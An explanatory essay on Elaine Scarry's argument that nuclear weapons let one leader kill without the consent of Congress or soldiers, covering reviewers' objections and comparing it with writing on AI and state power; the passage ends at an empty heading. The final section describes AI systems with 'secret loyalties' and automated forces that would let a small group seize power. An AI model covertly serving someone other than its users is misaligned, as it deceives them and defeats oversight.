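# Elaine Scarry's Thermonuclear Monarchy and the concentration of state power through AI

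## What does Thermonuclear Monarchy argue?

*Thermonuclear Monarchy: Choosing Between Democracy and Doom* (2014), a work of political theory by the American literary scholar Elaine Scarry, argues that no country can have both nuclear weapons and democracy, because the weapons let one leader kill millions of people without the consent of the legislature or the population. Scarry calls such a state a thermonuclear monarchy, even if its leader is fairly elected. Her central fear is that a technology can free a ruler from needing other people's cooperation. Recent writing about artificial intelligence raises a similar worry, that machines could replace the soldiers and officials on whom rulers have always depended.

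Scarry has taught in Harvard's English department for more than thirty years and, according to The Paris Review's *The Art of Nonfiction No. 12*, now devotes much of her energy to opposing nuclear weapons. *Thermonuclear Monarchy* grew out of her first book, *The Body in Pain* (1985), whose first two chapters cover torture and war. She wanted to know why prohibitions on torture are absolute while every prohibition on war has exceptions, and she concluded that the difference was consent. A person being tortured consents to nothing, whereas conventional war, in a remark of hers quoted by the geographer Derek Gregory, "allows many levels of consent". Nuclear war is like torture in this respect, since the people it would kill have no say. *A Literary Scholar's Voice in the Wilderness* (Schneider, 2014), a profile in the Chronicle of Higher Education, reports that Scarry began *Thermonuclear Monarchy*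 in earnest a year after *The Body in Pain* came out and worked on it for 28 years. She published several of its arguments long before the book appeared, in *War and the Social Contract* (Scarry, 1991), an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review.

### One person's order

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power called sole authority. If warning systems detect an attack, the president joins an emergency call in which the defense secretary and senior military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, describe the threat and the options. A military aide always stays nearby with the "football", a satchel that reportedly holds a book of war plans. The president chooses a plan, gives identifying codes from a card (the "biscuit") and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which carries it out. According to the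 Congressional Research Service, the president needs no one's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must obey lawful orders, and doubts about whether a strike is lawful would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The president can also order a strike before an enemy has fired; the United States has never declared a no-first-use policy. In *All the King's Weapons*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) traces sole authority largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948 and the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024.

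During the impeachment proceedings of 1974, Richard Nixon told the press that with one telephone call from his office he could have 70 million people killed in less than half an hour. In *The Intimate Life of Violence*, an interview with Evans (2017), Scarry pointed out that Nixon was then losing his legitimate authority. She thinks leaders in that position reach for displays of another kind of power.

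Scarry's book counts ten occasions after the Second World War on which four presidents contemplated using nuclear weapons: Eisenhower twice, Kennedy three times, Johnson once and Nixon four times. Scarry (2017), in *In the United States, Just 1 Person Has the Power to Kill*, identified Eisenhower's two as the Taiwan Straits crisis of 1954 and Berlin in 1959, and said Johnson considered a strike to stop China from getting the bomb. Kennedy's three rely on a statement by Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, that the administration came within "a hair's breadth" of war with Russia, which is a looser test than a president weighing a strike. Harvard Magazine's 2014 profile, *Nuclear Weapons Are Incompatible With the U.S. Constitution and Democracy*, gives a total of nine because it leaves Vietnam out of Nixon's share. Scarry is less concerned with the exact number than with how long the public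 took to find out. Citizens knew of the Cuban missile crisis while it was happening, but learned of the others three or four decades later, when the papers were released.

### The argument in steps

Taken apart, Scarry's reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People form governments to protect themselves from injury. That agreement, the social contract, therefore puts obstacles in the way of anyone who wants to injure, and the largest obstacles belong in front of war.
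2. The US Constitution has two of them. Congress must declare a war (Article I, Section 8), and the people who have to fight it must be willing to. Scarry finds the second consent in the Second Amendment, the right to bear arms.
3. Some weapons allow a very few people to kill very many. Scarry calls these "out-of-ratio" weapons. Firing one takes neither a vote in Congress nor an army of willing citizens, so both brakes stop working.
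4. A leader who can kill on that scale without either consent holds a monarch's power over war, whatever the rest of the constitution provides.

Scarry concludes that a country has to give up either nuclear weapons or the social contract. She ends her first chapter by calling the two "mutually exclusive" and asking the reader which it will be.

In 1991, Scarry answered an obvious objection to the first premise, that war is an emergency and leaves no time for consent. In her reading, Locke's theory of consent exists to distinguish societies formed by agreement from societies formed by force of arms. A society formed by agreement comes closest to becoming the other kind when it takes up weapons, so that is when consent should be most explicit. The delay is intended, and she quotes Joseph Story, the nineteenth-century Supreme Court justice, who wrote that a republic should find it difficult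 to declare war and easy to make peace. She calls useful obstruction "clogging", a word she borrows from James Madison. She told Schneider that clogging is bad if it stops an ambulance, but "not bad if what you're trying to stop is injuring".

Congress is the more familiar of the two brakes. In *Democracy and Nuclear Weapons Cannot Co-Exist*, a talk at MIT, Scarry (2016) compared Eisenhower's deliberations over Taiwan and Berlin with the formal declarations of war the United States has made in five conflicts, most recently the Second World War. For the declarations, members of Congress debated a clear set of sentences in public, as equals, and then voted. Eisenhower's advisers were his subordinates and took no vote, and on her account nobody contested or tested the reasons for a strike. The framers gave the power to declare war to the largest body available, both chambers of Congress together,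 rather than to the president or a single chamber. In the 1991 article, Scarry therefore rejected a compromise proposed by several legal scholars, under which a small committee of Congress would approve any first use, because it would still leave the decision to too few people. She also noted that members of Congress had challenged presidential first use in court. In 1987 a federal judge in California held that the challenge was not yet ripe for decision, but allowed that it might raise a new question for the Supreme Court.

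### The second brake: people who have to fight

Scarry also blames nuclear weapons for the decline of declarations of war in conventional conflicts. She argues that presidents who could start a nuclear war alone stopped treating Article I as binding even when they sent conventional troops, so the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without declaring war. Those wars still needed soldiers, however, so soldiers and the draft-age public could still object. This second form of consent, from the people who would have to fight, is the more original half of her argument.

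In *War and the Social Contract*, Scarry builds the argument from Kant and Hobbes, who are seldom on the same side. Kant held that the people who pay for a war should have the decisive voice on whether to fight it, because the head of state passes the cost on to them. Hobbes, writing about the English Civil War, observed that war already depends on consent. If an army forces people to obey the law, he asked, "what shall force the army?" Scarry connects the two views through the physical fact that somebody has to carry the guns. A leader who wants a war must therefore persuade many people to pick up weapons, and keep them persuaded for as long as the fighting lasts. Kings also had to persuade men to fight and others to pay, according to a passage from the book quoted in Open Letters Monthly's *The Danelaw* (2014).

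People give or refuse this consent at two points. One is the threshold, when the state calls them up. Late in the War of 1812, the secretary of war proposed a draft, but so many people resisted it as unconstitutional that it was never enacted. Lincoln's conscription bill set off the New York draft riots of 1863. During the Vietnam War, draft resistance became a continuing vote on the war. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel, on whom Scarry draws, credited the antiwar movement with bringing down a sitting president in 1968 before any national vote was held.

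The other point is inside the war, among those who have already agreed to go. Here are the main cases from the 1991 article, with what Scarry takes from each:

| War | What people did | What followed, on Scarry's account |
|---|---|---|
| War of 1812 | Soldiers, sailors and civilians gave it little support | The United States got out of the war relatively quickly |
| American Civil War | Nearly 250,000 eligible white Southerners deserted or avoided conscription | The Confederate army collapsed |
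| First World War, France, 1917 | Mutinies in sixteen corps; desertions reached 21,174, against 509 in 1914 | French leaders feared that they could no longer fight the war |
| First World War, Germany, 1918 | The fleet refused to sail against the British | The refusal spread into a general uprising |
| Britain, 1919 | Troops awaiting discharge struck and marched, from Folkestone to Canada | Churchill could not send them to fight the Bolsheviks |

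The British case is the clearest, because a politician admitted the reason. Churchill wanted to intervene in Russia on the side of the Whites, but wrote to Lloyd George that "our orders would not be obeyed, I regret to say". On the Confederate case, Scarry told Harvard Magazine that 250,000 soldiers deserted, but the estimate in her own article also includes men who never joined. In a footnote she gives a more recent example, of repression at home rather than war abroad. In December 1989 Romanian soldiers sided with the crowds they had orders to suppress, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell.

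Scarry argues that soldiers who fight are agreeing to fight, and that a war cannot go on without them. Strikes and mutinies show that soldiers can refuse, so she treats their fighting at other times as consent. She does not claim that armies refuse often. France, Germany and Britain kept the First World War going for years, and the United States did fight in Vietnam. "Soldiers ratify a war," she told the magazine, using a verb from constitutional law. A constitutional amendment has to pass Congress and then be ratified by the states, and Scarry thinks the framers designed war to require a similar combination of approval from the central government and from people across the country.

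So far, this second gate could simply be a result of fighting with muskets, which need people to carry them, rather than a legal requirement. Scarry concedes this, and suggests that the framers might well have thought the gate needed no legal protection. Alexander Hamilton and Madison both argued in the *Federalist* papers that a president could never gather enough military force to threaten the country's liberties, because that would require gathering people, who would not allow it. Their argument depended on the weapons of the 1780s. Once a weapon works without a population to carry it, leaders don't need to ask the population anything, "either at the opening of war or throughout its duration".

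The Second Amendment matters so much to Scarry because, if the Constitution protects the consent of those who fight, a weapon that removes it is unconstitutional. If that consent depended only on how guns work, a new kind of weapon could remove it legally. She reads the amendment to mean that the whole population must share authority over the country's power to injure, whatever that power is, just as it shares the vote. She does not mean that everyone should own a gun, and she favours gun laws. She applies the principle even to a country that wants no weapons, citing Gandhi, who demanded that Britain restore arms to Indians and thought they could decide afterwards whether to use them. Her evidence is mostly historical. The amendment came out of the state conventions that ratified the Constitution, where delegates feared a standing army controlled by the executive and wanted citizen militias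 as a counterweight. She admitted in 1991 that the Supreme Court's few rulings on the amendment were muddled, and she called for a new interpretation. The Georgetown law professor David Koplow told Schneider that he had not seen anyone use the Second Amendment to argue for nuclear disarmament before, and reviewers have found this argument the most surprising part of the book.

Scarry draws on Locke, who wrote that a person is worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 single men. A commander can turn all his men on the same victim, while single men each act on their own aims. But Locke's commander still has to get 100,000 people to obey. A nuclear weapon removes this check because it puts the injuring power of a whole army into an object that one leader controls. Scarry also uses Locke's story about the Roman emperor Caligula,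 who wished that the people had a single neck so that he could kill them all with one blow. She told her MIT audience that nuclear weapons have fulfilled this wish, and it makes little difference that modern presidents are "ordinarily much nicer people than Caligula".

Hobbes takes up far more of the book, roughly its middle third. Cold War strategists had used him to justify the arms race, arguing that life without a strong ruler is a war of all against all, so the ruler should have overwhelming weapons. Scarry thinks they reversed his meaning. In her reading, Hobbes wants peace and designs the state to limit a ruler's capacity to injure. Subjects owe obedience in nearly everything, but the ruler needs their consent to expose them to injury or have them injure others, and they may have grounds to refuse. She finds support even in his translation of the *Iliad*, where she thinks his choice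 of words favours the soldier who dissents.

### From defence to the rest of government

Scarry argues that a nation that gives up its two brakes has changed its form of government "whether or not the weapons are ever actually fired". "A country is its arrangements for national defense," she writes. She calls it tempting but mistaken to think that the president is a monarch only for the half hour of a nuclear crisis and that the country otherwise governs itself.

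She describes several ways the change spreads. In her account, Congress lost its gravest duty and then the habit of acting like a serious body. She says it was "infantilized", and links this to later complaints that it is dysfunctional. Executives, she argues, learned to treat their control of nuclear weapons as a justification for other powers. In an interview excerpted in the notes to the radio programme *Are We Numb to Nukes?* (2014), Scarry recalls former vice president Dick Cheney answering questions on television about torture and Guantanamo. By her paraphrase, he replied that what the administration had done was nothing compared with the power of a president who is followed day and night by an aide carrying a nuclear briefcase.

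Scarry argues that nuclear weapons also change the population. She holds that civil standing in the United States has followed military standing. Black men won the vote after 180,000 Black soldiers had served in the Civil War, and eighteen-year-olds won it after teenagers had fought in Vietnam. If so, people with no part in their country's defence lose one of their claims to be heard. In a 2018 conversation published as *An Interview with Elaine Scarry* (Ablow, 2019), she said that over seven decades Americans had "internalized the fact that they're worthless" in defending the country, and had fallen silent. These causal claims are broad, and she supports them more with examples than by trying to separate the bomb's influence from other changes in American government after 1945.

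Scarry's main remedy is for every nuclear state to abolish its nuclear weapons through its own constitution, and she points to articles in the French, Indian and Russian constitutions that might support this. She considers abolition practical. John Ainslie, a Scottish disarmament researcher, drew up a timetable for dismantling Britain's arsenal in which some steps take hours and others several years. *The Floor of the World* (Scarry, 2014), an excerpt from the book, argues that a president, Congress or the Supreme Court could correct the problem, and that the population must insist on it if none of them acts.

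Scarry's other remedies would restore the checks on going to war. She argues that Congress should take back the power to declare war and impeach any president who fights without a declaration. A restored military draft would spread responsibility for war across the whole citizenry. Presidents should report close calls promptly, perhaps by stating in each year's State of the Union address how often they had considered a nuclear option. But a draft can spread responsibility only for wars that need soldiers. It wouldn't involve the population in launching a submarine's missiles, so her programme has to rely mainly on abolishing nuclear weapons. In the meantime, she looks to the few people who still have to relay or carry out a nuclear order. She told Evans that the dissent of missile launch officers and secretaries of defense "can dismantle thermonuclear monarchy".

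## Does the argument hold for nuclear weapons?

Scarry's reviewers mostly accepted that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone. They doubted her account of how presidents came to have that power, and doubted that abolishing the weapons is the only remedy.

### What the reviewers objected to

Richard Rhodes, the historian who wrote *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, reviewed the book for the New York Times, and Business Standard's *Absolute power* reprints his review. Rhodes found Scarry's legal argument interesting but highly abstract. He thought she had passed over "the crux of the matter", which is why no leader since Truman in 1945 has dared to use a nuclear weapon. Nixon, for example, boasted that he could order a nuclear attack by telephone, but he never ordered one.

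Scarry could answer that her subject is who holds the power, and that a ruler who never uses a power still has it. A president who holds back for fear of retaliation still decides without asking for anyone's consent. This is a good defence of the word "monarchy", but it does less to explain eighty-one years of restraint. Readers need that explanation to judge how dangerous the arrangement is.

Rhodes also argued that the second brake had already gone. The United States ended the draft after popular resistance to the Vietnam War, and a professional army "ultimately answers to the commander in chief, not to the people". This is awkward for Scarry, because she admires that resistance as a vote by the population, yet it helped to end the system that gave the population its vote. She could reply that volunteers can still refuse to enlist or to fight, and that the British troops who defied Churchill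 in 1919 were already in uniform. But volunteers are a small, self-selected part of the country, so their willingness to fight is weak evidence of anyone else's. Scarry more or less accepts this by calling for a new draft. If she is right to want one, a change in recruitment policy did much of the damage independently of nuclear weapons.

In his 2015 review "Bomb Control" in *Issues in Science and Technology*, William Lanouette pointed out that the Roman Republic allowed for a constitutional dictator in emergencies. This precedent suggests that a state can give one person great power for a time and remain a republic. The comparison fails because the dictator's power was temporary. He normally served for six months at most, and he also needed soldiers to do anything. An American president holds the nuclear power throughout the term, emergency or not, and passes it to the next president.

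Lanouette also found Scarry's choice between the Constitution and the arsenal too simple, since nuclear states had cut their warheads from more than 60,000 in the late 1980s to about 10,000. The cuts make the world safer, but the same person still controls the remaining weapons. His better suggestion, borrowed from the Union of Concerned Scientists and others, is to take land-based missiles off high alert. The president would no longer have to fire them within minutes or risk losing them, because submarines could still retaliate later. That would leave hours or days to confer with Congress and allies. A president with more time could still consult nobody, so a law would have to require consultation. But the proposal removes the main practical excuse for sole authority while keeping the weapons, an option that Scarry's either/or leaves out.

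### Five declared wars

Rhodes wrote that Congress had "long ago ceded most of its war-making power to the imperial presidency". Scarry agrees that Congress ceded this power, and she blames nuclear weapons. The official record only partly supports her.

According to the U.S. Senate's *About Declarations of War by Congress*, Congress has declared war 11 times, first against Great Britain in 1812 and last against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania in June 1942. Those 11 declarations cover five wars, because Congress voted on each enemy separately. Elsea and Weed (2013) point out in *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* that each declaration followed a request from the president.

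Over the same period, presidents used force far more often than Congress declared war. The Congressional Research Service report *Instances of Use of United States Armed Forces Abroad, 1798-2023* (Torreon and Plagakis, 2023) lists hundreds of cases. Most of those before the Second World War were brief landings by marines or sailors. In 1854, for example, the navy bombarded and burned a Nicaraguan port to avenge an insult to an American diplomat. A few were longer conflicts, including a naval war with France from 1798 to 1800 and two wars with the Barbary states of North Africa. Congress authorized these wars by statute but never declared them. Undeclared war is therefore about as old as the country, so it can't have originated with nuclear weapons.

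But the pattern changed after 1945. The United States had declared its largest foreign wars until then, and it has declared none since. The longest earlier gap between declared wars, from the Mexican War to the Spanish-American War, was 52 years, and the current gap is 84. The Korean War is Scarry's best case because it began five years after Hiroshima and, of the eight undeclared wars that Torreon and Plagakis single out, is the only one that Congress never authorized in any form.

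Congress gave some kind of authorization for Vietnam, the Gulf War of 1991 and the Iraq war of 2003. The Kirkus review of Scarry's book complained that she never explains how such votes differ from a declaration of war. Her own description of declarations offers a possible reply. In a declaration, Congress tests a definite case against a named enemy, while an authorization can be much looser. The 2001 resolution after the September 11 attacks let the president determine which nations, organizations and people were responsible. But Congress could remove this difference by drafting its authorizations more tightly.

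Kirkus's more damaging objection is that Scarry doesn't separate the effects of nuclear weapons from those of other technologies and political ideas. The United States also acquired a large permanent army and joined the United Nations in the same years, and formal declarations of war have become rare even among countries that never had the bomb. One country's history isn't enough to determine which of these causes concentrated power.

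The current war with Iran shows how far a president can go with conventional weapons. In June 2026 both chambers of Congress voted to end it, the first time both had done so (Murray, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*, 2026). By July, Finucane and Bridgeman were accusing the president of defying Congress (*How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, 2026). Later that month the Senate rejected another attempt to limit the war, soon after the House had adopted a separate measure (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*, 2026). The war was still going on in late November. Democrats had by then won both chambers for 2027, but Anderson noted that they would lack the votes to beat a filibuster on their own or to override a veto (*Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*, 2026).

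Article I requires a president to get a majority in Congress to start a war. But if a president starts one anyway, opponents need two thirds of each chamber to pass a law against it over a veto. Scarry might say that presidents became bold enough to do this because they had nuclear weapons. Perhaps they did, but they would still have the veto if the country gave those weapons up.

### From retaliation to a single decider

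In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (*Perspectives on Politics*, 2025), Sterre van Buuren, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, tests the thesis without relying on the American Constitution. She asks whether the citizens of any democracy could control nuclear weapons. She defines democracy by procedure alone, so a people could democratically choose nuclear war. She also grants that deterrence works and that the weapons are worth their risks, since a democracy that keeps them must believe both.

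Van Buuren describes three ways citizens can control a decision. In representative control, voters use elections to choose leaders, judge them and remove them. In pluralist control, parties, unions and other organizations press the government between elections. In participatory control, people take part directly, for instance through a referendum or a citizens' assembly. Van Buuren also counts fighting a war as participation, so Scarry's second brake is a form of participatory control. A democracy needs at least one of the three to give citizens real power over a policy.

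Nuclear launch decisions involve little of any of them. Executives make the decision in every nuclear state for which researchers have information. France has two military officials verify the president's order, and Israel requires two people to authorize a launch. Parliaments vote on defence budgets, but van Buuren points out that paying for an arsenal is not the same as consenting to a particular strike.

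The standard justification for leaving the decision to one person is speed. Van Buuren draws it from the political theorist Daniel Deudney, whose term "nuclear despotism" stands for the claim that the weapons themselves produce one-person rule over their use. The reasoning goes like this:

1. No country can reliably shoot down incoming ballistic missiles, so it relies on the threat of striking back.
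2. It has to order that strike before the attack destroys its weapons or kills the people who can authorize their use.
3. The missiles may arrive minutes after anyone detects them.
4. Representatives can't hold a debate in minutes, so one person has to decide.
5. An attack could come at any time, so that person has to hold the power permanently.

Van Buuren's simplest objection is that all this applies only to retaliation. A country considering a first strike has no missiles coming towards it. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. A government facing defeat, or trying to pre-empt an attack, might have less time, but still far more than a few minutes. It could involve a group of legislators or judges in the decision. If the target had no nuclear-armed defender, the government could even hold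 a wider debate, though this would warn the enemy.

Control over retaliation is harder to share, though van Buuren doubts several steps in the argument for this. Striking back can't stop missiles already in the air. A large country might save lives by destroying what remains of the enemy's arsenal, but a small one might have nothing left to save. According to one 1954 estimate, ten large thermonuclear warheads could effectively destroy the United Kingdom. Deterring an attack is a stronger reason to prepare for retaliation, but strategists disagree about how certain the threat must be. Thomas Schelling argued that uncertain threats can also deter, and if he is right, a country could accept a slower response.

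A country that waited before retaliating would probably still have its weapons. Missile submarines could fire days, weeks or even months after an attack, and India has chosen a strategy of delayed retaliation. The government is more vulnerable, because a single strike on the capital could kill everyone entitled to give the order. Britain therefore keeps sealed letters from the prime minister on its submarines for the crews to open after an attack, but voters can't judge these orders because they aren't allowed to read them. Van Buuren sees a paradox in this. Supporters of democracy want an elected leader to decide, so the decision has to be made before the missiles land, but deciding that quickly excludes everyone except the leader.

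Her conclusion is more modest than Deudney's. A country that wants the fastest and surest retaliation will end up with one person deciding, and fear gives every nuclear state a reason to want that kind of retaliation. But a country can involve more people in the decision if it accepts more uncertainty.

Secrecy weakens even the control that voters have through elections. Voters can't tell whether a candidate would ever fire nuclear weapons, because one who never would still has to sound willing to keep the bluff working. They also can't easily judge their choice later, because US nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to reach the public. In a 1953 essay that Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), the political scientist Robert Dahl worried that official secrecy had concentrated enormous decisions in a few hands. He also observed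 that relatively few people decide most policy in any real democracy, which is a fairer standard of comparison than a town meeting.

### Chosen limits and inherent limits

Van Buuren's main contribution is to separate the limits that governments have chosen from those that come with the weapons:

| Limit on democratic control | Chosen or inherent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One person orders a first strike | Chosen | There is usually time to consult others |
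| One person orders retaliation | Chosen, under strong pressure | It follows from wanting a fast and certain response |
| Secrecy | Mostly chosen | Governments could protect technical details and publish costs, risks and history |
| Speed | Inherent | The public can't withdraw its consent between launch and impact |
| Few hands | Inherent | A launch goes ahead without the public's help |
| Destructiveness | Inherent | War with a nuclear-armed enemy may leave no institutions to hold anyone responsible |
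| Global reach | Inherent | Everyone on earth bears the risk, but only citizens of nuclear states have any vote |

The inherent limits are not equally persuasive. On global reach, van Buuren calculates in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that if every American and every Russian voted on a nuclear war, only about 6% of humanity would have had a say. That is a serious moral complaint, but carbon emissions also harm people who have no vote in the country that produces them, and hardly any government is democratic by this standard. The argument from destructiveness depends on whether the enemy can hit back. If it can't, the attacker's own voters and courts would still be there to punish the leader after the strike.

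Every case involves speed and a small number of people, the two features Scarry built her second brake around. Van Buuren estimates that even a highly automated conventional war takes thousands of people, while a nuclear one takes only a handful. This part of Scarry's argument holds without her reading of the Second Amendment.

Van Buuren also agrees with Scarry that nuclear weapons and democracy are incompatible, but in a narrower sense. She calls a nuclear-armed democracy "restricted" because its citizens can't fully control one very important decision, though they can still govern themselves in other matters and regain some control over this one. Scarry's larger claim, that this loss of control spreads to the rest of government, would need separate evidence.

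### Petrov and the few who could refuse

A nuclear launch still takes a few people, and Scarry puts some hope in their dissent. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles.

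Petrov may have prevented a catastrophe, but unlike the soldiers in Scarry's examples, he did not refuse to fight. Nobody had ordered him to fire, and he had no authority to. He made a factual judgement about whether the missiles were real. The German sailors of 1918 refused their orders because they thought the fight was no longer worth their lives. A population that refuses to fight makes the same kind of judgement as the sailors, which Petrov's job did not require.

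Disobedience in a nuclear crisis also involves far fewer people than mass desertion. When tens of thousands of soldiers desert, no single person's choice settles the war, and a general can't solve the problem by reassigning people. In 1983, a great deal depended on which officer was on duty. Petrov later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that a colleague would have reported an attack. Armed forces also select and train launch crews to carry out valid orders, and the public has no say in who serves. An officer who blocked an elected president's lawful order would be one more person deciding alone, even if everyone were grateful afterwards. Van Buuren rightly lists disobedience with technical failure and the weather among the things that have prevented accidents, because it is a form of luck that a country can't plan on.

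### Bills on first use

Congress could remove one of the chosen limits by passing a law. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in January 2025 would bar federal money for a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. By June 2026 the bill had only been referred to the Foreign Relations Committee, according to Congress Docket's tracking page, *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025). The House version had also stopped at committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters will have to start again, as they did in April 2023.

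The bill closely matches van Buuren's analysis. It would restore Congress's check in cases where there is usually time to use it, and leave retaliation to the president. A weaker proposal from Rep. Scott Peters, the Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025, would require the defense secretary to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal. This check would depend on a subordinate whom the president appoints and can dismiss.

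Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a security think tank, thought that Congress was unlikely to ban first use before or during a severe crisis, and that a ban might not help. He argued that in the worst cases there is no time for a democratic process, and the wisdom and temperament of the person deciding matter most. This argument is persuasive for the last minutes before an attack lands, but much less so for a first strike that a president has days to consider.

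Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (October 30, 2026) reported an appeal to Congress to prevent such a strike. Iran has no known nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the need for speed would be a poor reason to leave the decision to one person. But a bill restricting first use would face the same filibuster and veto as the bills to end the war, and the president could veto it to protect his own power.

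## Which arguments about AI and state power resemble Scarry's?

Scarry argues that nuclear weapons need so few people that the rest of the population has no chance to refuse. Her critics have done little to weaken this part of her argument, and it recurs in recent writing on AI.

No prominent work on AI and state power appears to cite *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, so Scarry and the writers on AI probably reached their similar arguments independently. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit also known for its work on AI risk, hosts the slides from Scarry's 2016 talk at an MIT meeting called Reducing the Dangers of Nuclear War, but that is not evidence that anyone in AI read her book.

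Scarry writes in her slides that the Constitution puts many "intervening layers of resistant humanity" in the way of war. Writers on AI describe similar layers, usually without referring to the Constitution, and ask what happens when machines replace them.

### People who can refuse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments look after their populations largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The researchers suspect that this need is a stronger check on governments than voting, though voting is more visible.

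On their account, the police, intelligence services and military tie a government to its people in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. The forces can also refuse particular orders, either as whole organizations or one person at a time. AI would weaken both ties by replacing the people in these forces. Better surveillance might also let a government break up protests before they grew.

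The Romanian soldiers who sided with the crowds in 1989 are an example of both ties, and Scarry uses them to make much the same point. But Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about a government's power over its own people, whereas her main subject is war. She also treats the arrangement as a contract, while they treat it as a by-product of the state's dependence and don't claim that anyone agreed to it.

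Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence comes from taxation. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and political scientists have found that such "rentier states" can more easily ignore them. Profits from AI might have the same effect. Norway is a reason for caution, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find it easier to disregard voters, though they don't expect elections to disappear. Scarry makes the related claim that civil standing follows military standing, and her MIT slides add the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote, to her examples.

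In the bleaker scenarios of *Gradual Disempowerment*, however, politicians lose control along with everyone else, because AI systems draft the laws, interpret them and run the agencies. The public loses democratic control, but power is not concentrated in any person, so the paper has no equivalent of Scarry's monarch.

Writers on coups focus on a person who seizes power. Even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and they can desert him. Automated forces that obeyed only him would end that dependence. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, the researcher Tom Davidson discusses how a small group might use AI to take power. His scenarios include rapid military automation and "secret loyalties", meaning AI systems that covertly serve someone other than their official users. A conventional plotter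 has to win over part of the army and hope that the rest doesn't intervene, but if the army were automated, he might only need to control its software.

Davidson shares Scarry's premise that a technology can let very few people overpower very many, but not her premise that the danger exists even when the rightful officeholder is in charge. Preventing every coup would therefore not answer her objection. She told Harvard Magazine that people already understood the risk of accidents and of terrorists seizing a weapon, but that the biggest danger was the belief that anyone's possession of nuclear weapons could be "legitimate".

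### Consent to a war

Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, has the longest list of things that automation might remove. Fisher calls them implicit guardrails: habits and frictions that restrain the powerful although no law requires them. Employees quit or tell reporters what they have seen. Soldiers are reluctant to fire on their own civilians. A conspiracy becomes harder to maintain with each person who joins it. Rulers also need a living population, and Fisher's example is the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a quarter of Cambodia's people and were then too weak to resist a Vietnamese invasion. (Fisher also cites Petrov, wrongly, as a man who refused to launch nuclear weapons.)

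Fisher writes that people "get a vote by choosing who they will work for". This closely resembles Scarry's remark that soldiers ratify a war, and Fisher also applies the idea to war. Wars are unpopular because they compel citizens to fight and die. Air campaigns put fewer soldiers at risk and have met less public opposition, so a ground war fought entirely by machines might meet hardly any. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point, that a war's casualties create political barriers to fighting it.

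That is almost exactly Scarry's second brake, though casualties can't be the only source of opposition. The United States used air strikes against Iran in 2026, and both chambers of Congress still voted to end the war. Their votes didn't stop it, and it's unclear whether a draft would have.

Fisher thinks the guardrails were never written into law and wants new laws before automation removes them, but Scarry thinks the framers wrote the one on military power into the Second Amendment. If courts rejected her reading, she would be in Fisher's position, defending a check that existed only because armies happened to need people.

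*The AI Risk Spectrum* sets out a case for replacing soldiers with machines. Fear, anger and exhaustion lead soldiers to commit war crimes, and a well-designed machine might follow humanitarian law more consistently. The discretion that lets soldiers refuse orders also lets them commit atrocities without orders, and Scarry's examples are nearly all refusals. But this argument is about how armies fight. Even if the machines never harmed a civilian unlawfully, using them would still remove soldiers' judgment about whether the war should go on.

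### The rifle and the vote

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 forum essay, comes closest to Scarry's reading of the Second Amendment. It links democracy to the kind of fighter who wins wars. Armoured horsemen needed long training and expensive equipment, which autocracies could supply more easily. Guns then gave the advantage to large numbers of ordinary men, and a knight in a castle could no longer count on defeating a peasant revolt. Drones and mass surveillance may shift the advantage again. A government could produce weapons whether or not it was popular, and robots might follow orders "that human soldiers would balk at". Rulers have sometimes recruited their enforcers from a different ethnic group so that they would feel less for the people they policed. The author thinks autonomous weapons would provide that indifference on a much larger scale.

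Readers of the essay raised good objections. One pointed out that pikes, longbows and guns had beaten cavalry by about 1500, and asked why democracy had not followed. Another thought that rights are won by a large class of skilled fighters, such as the heavy infantry of Athens, rather than by interchangeable peasants. If so, drones could even help democracy, provided that armies needed many skilled people to operate them.

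A third reader doubted that robots could keep control of a country, arguing that an occupier or dictator has to persuade people to accept his rule because a hostile population can deny him nearly everything of value. The reader made an exception for a ruler willing to kill or drive out the inhabitants. Another commenter replied that a country can win a modern war by destroying its enemy's capacity to fight, without occupying it. The third reader's objection weakens the essay's argument more than Scarry's, because she writes about the power to kill people, not to govern them afterwards.

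In both the essay and the book, political power depends on a share in the means of fighting. According to the essay, people who no longer matter in war will lose their influence, whatever their rights are. Scarry argues that people have a right to that share and that the government has broken the law by taking it away. If the essay's prediction is correct, winning her case in court might not help people for long.

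### Acting before Congress can

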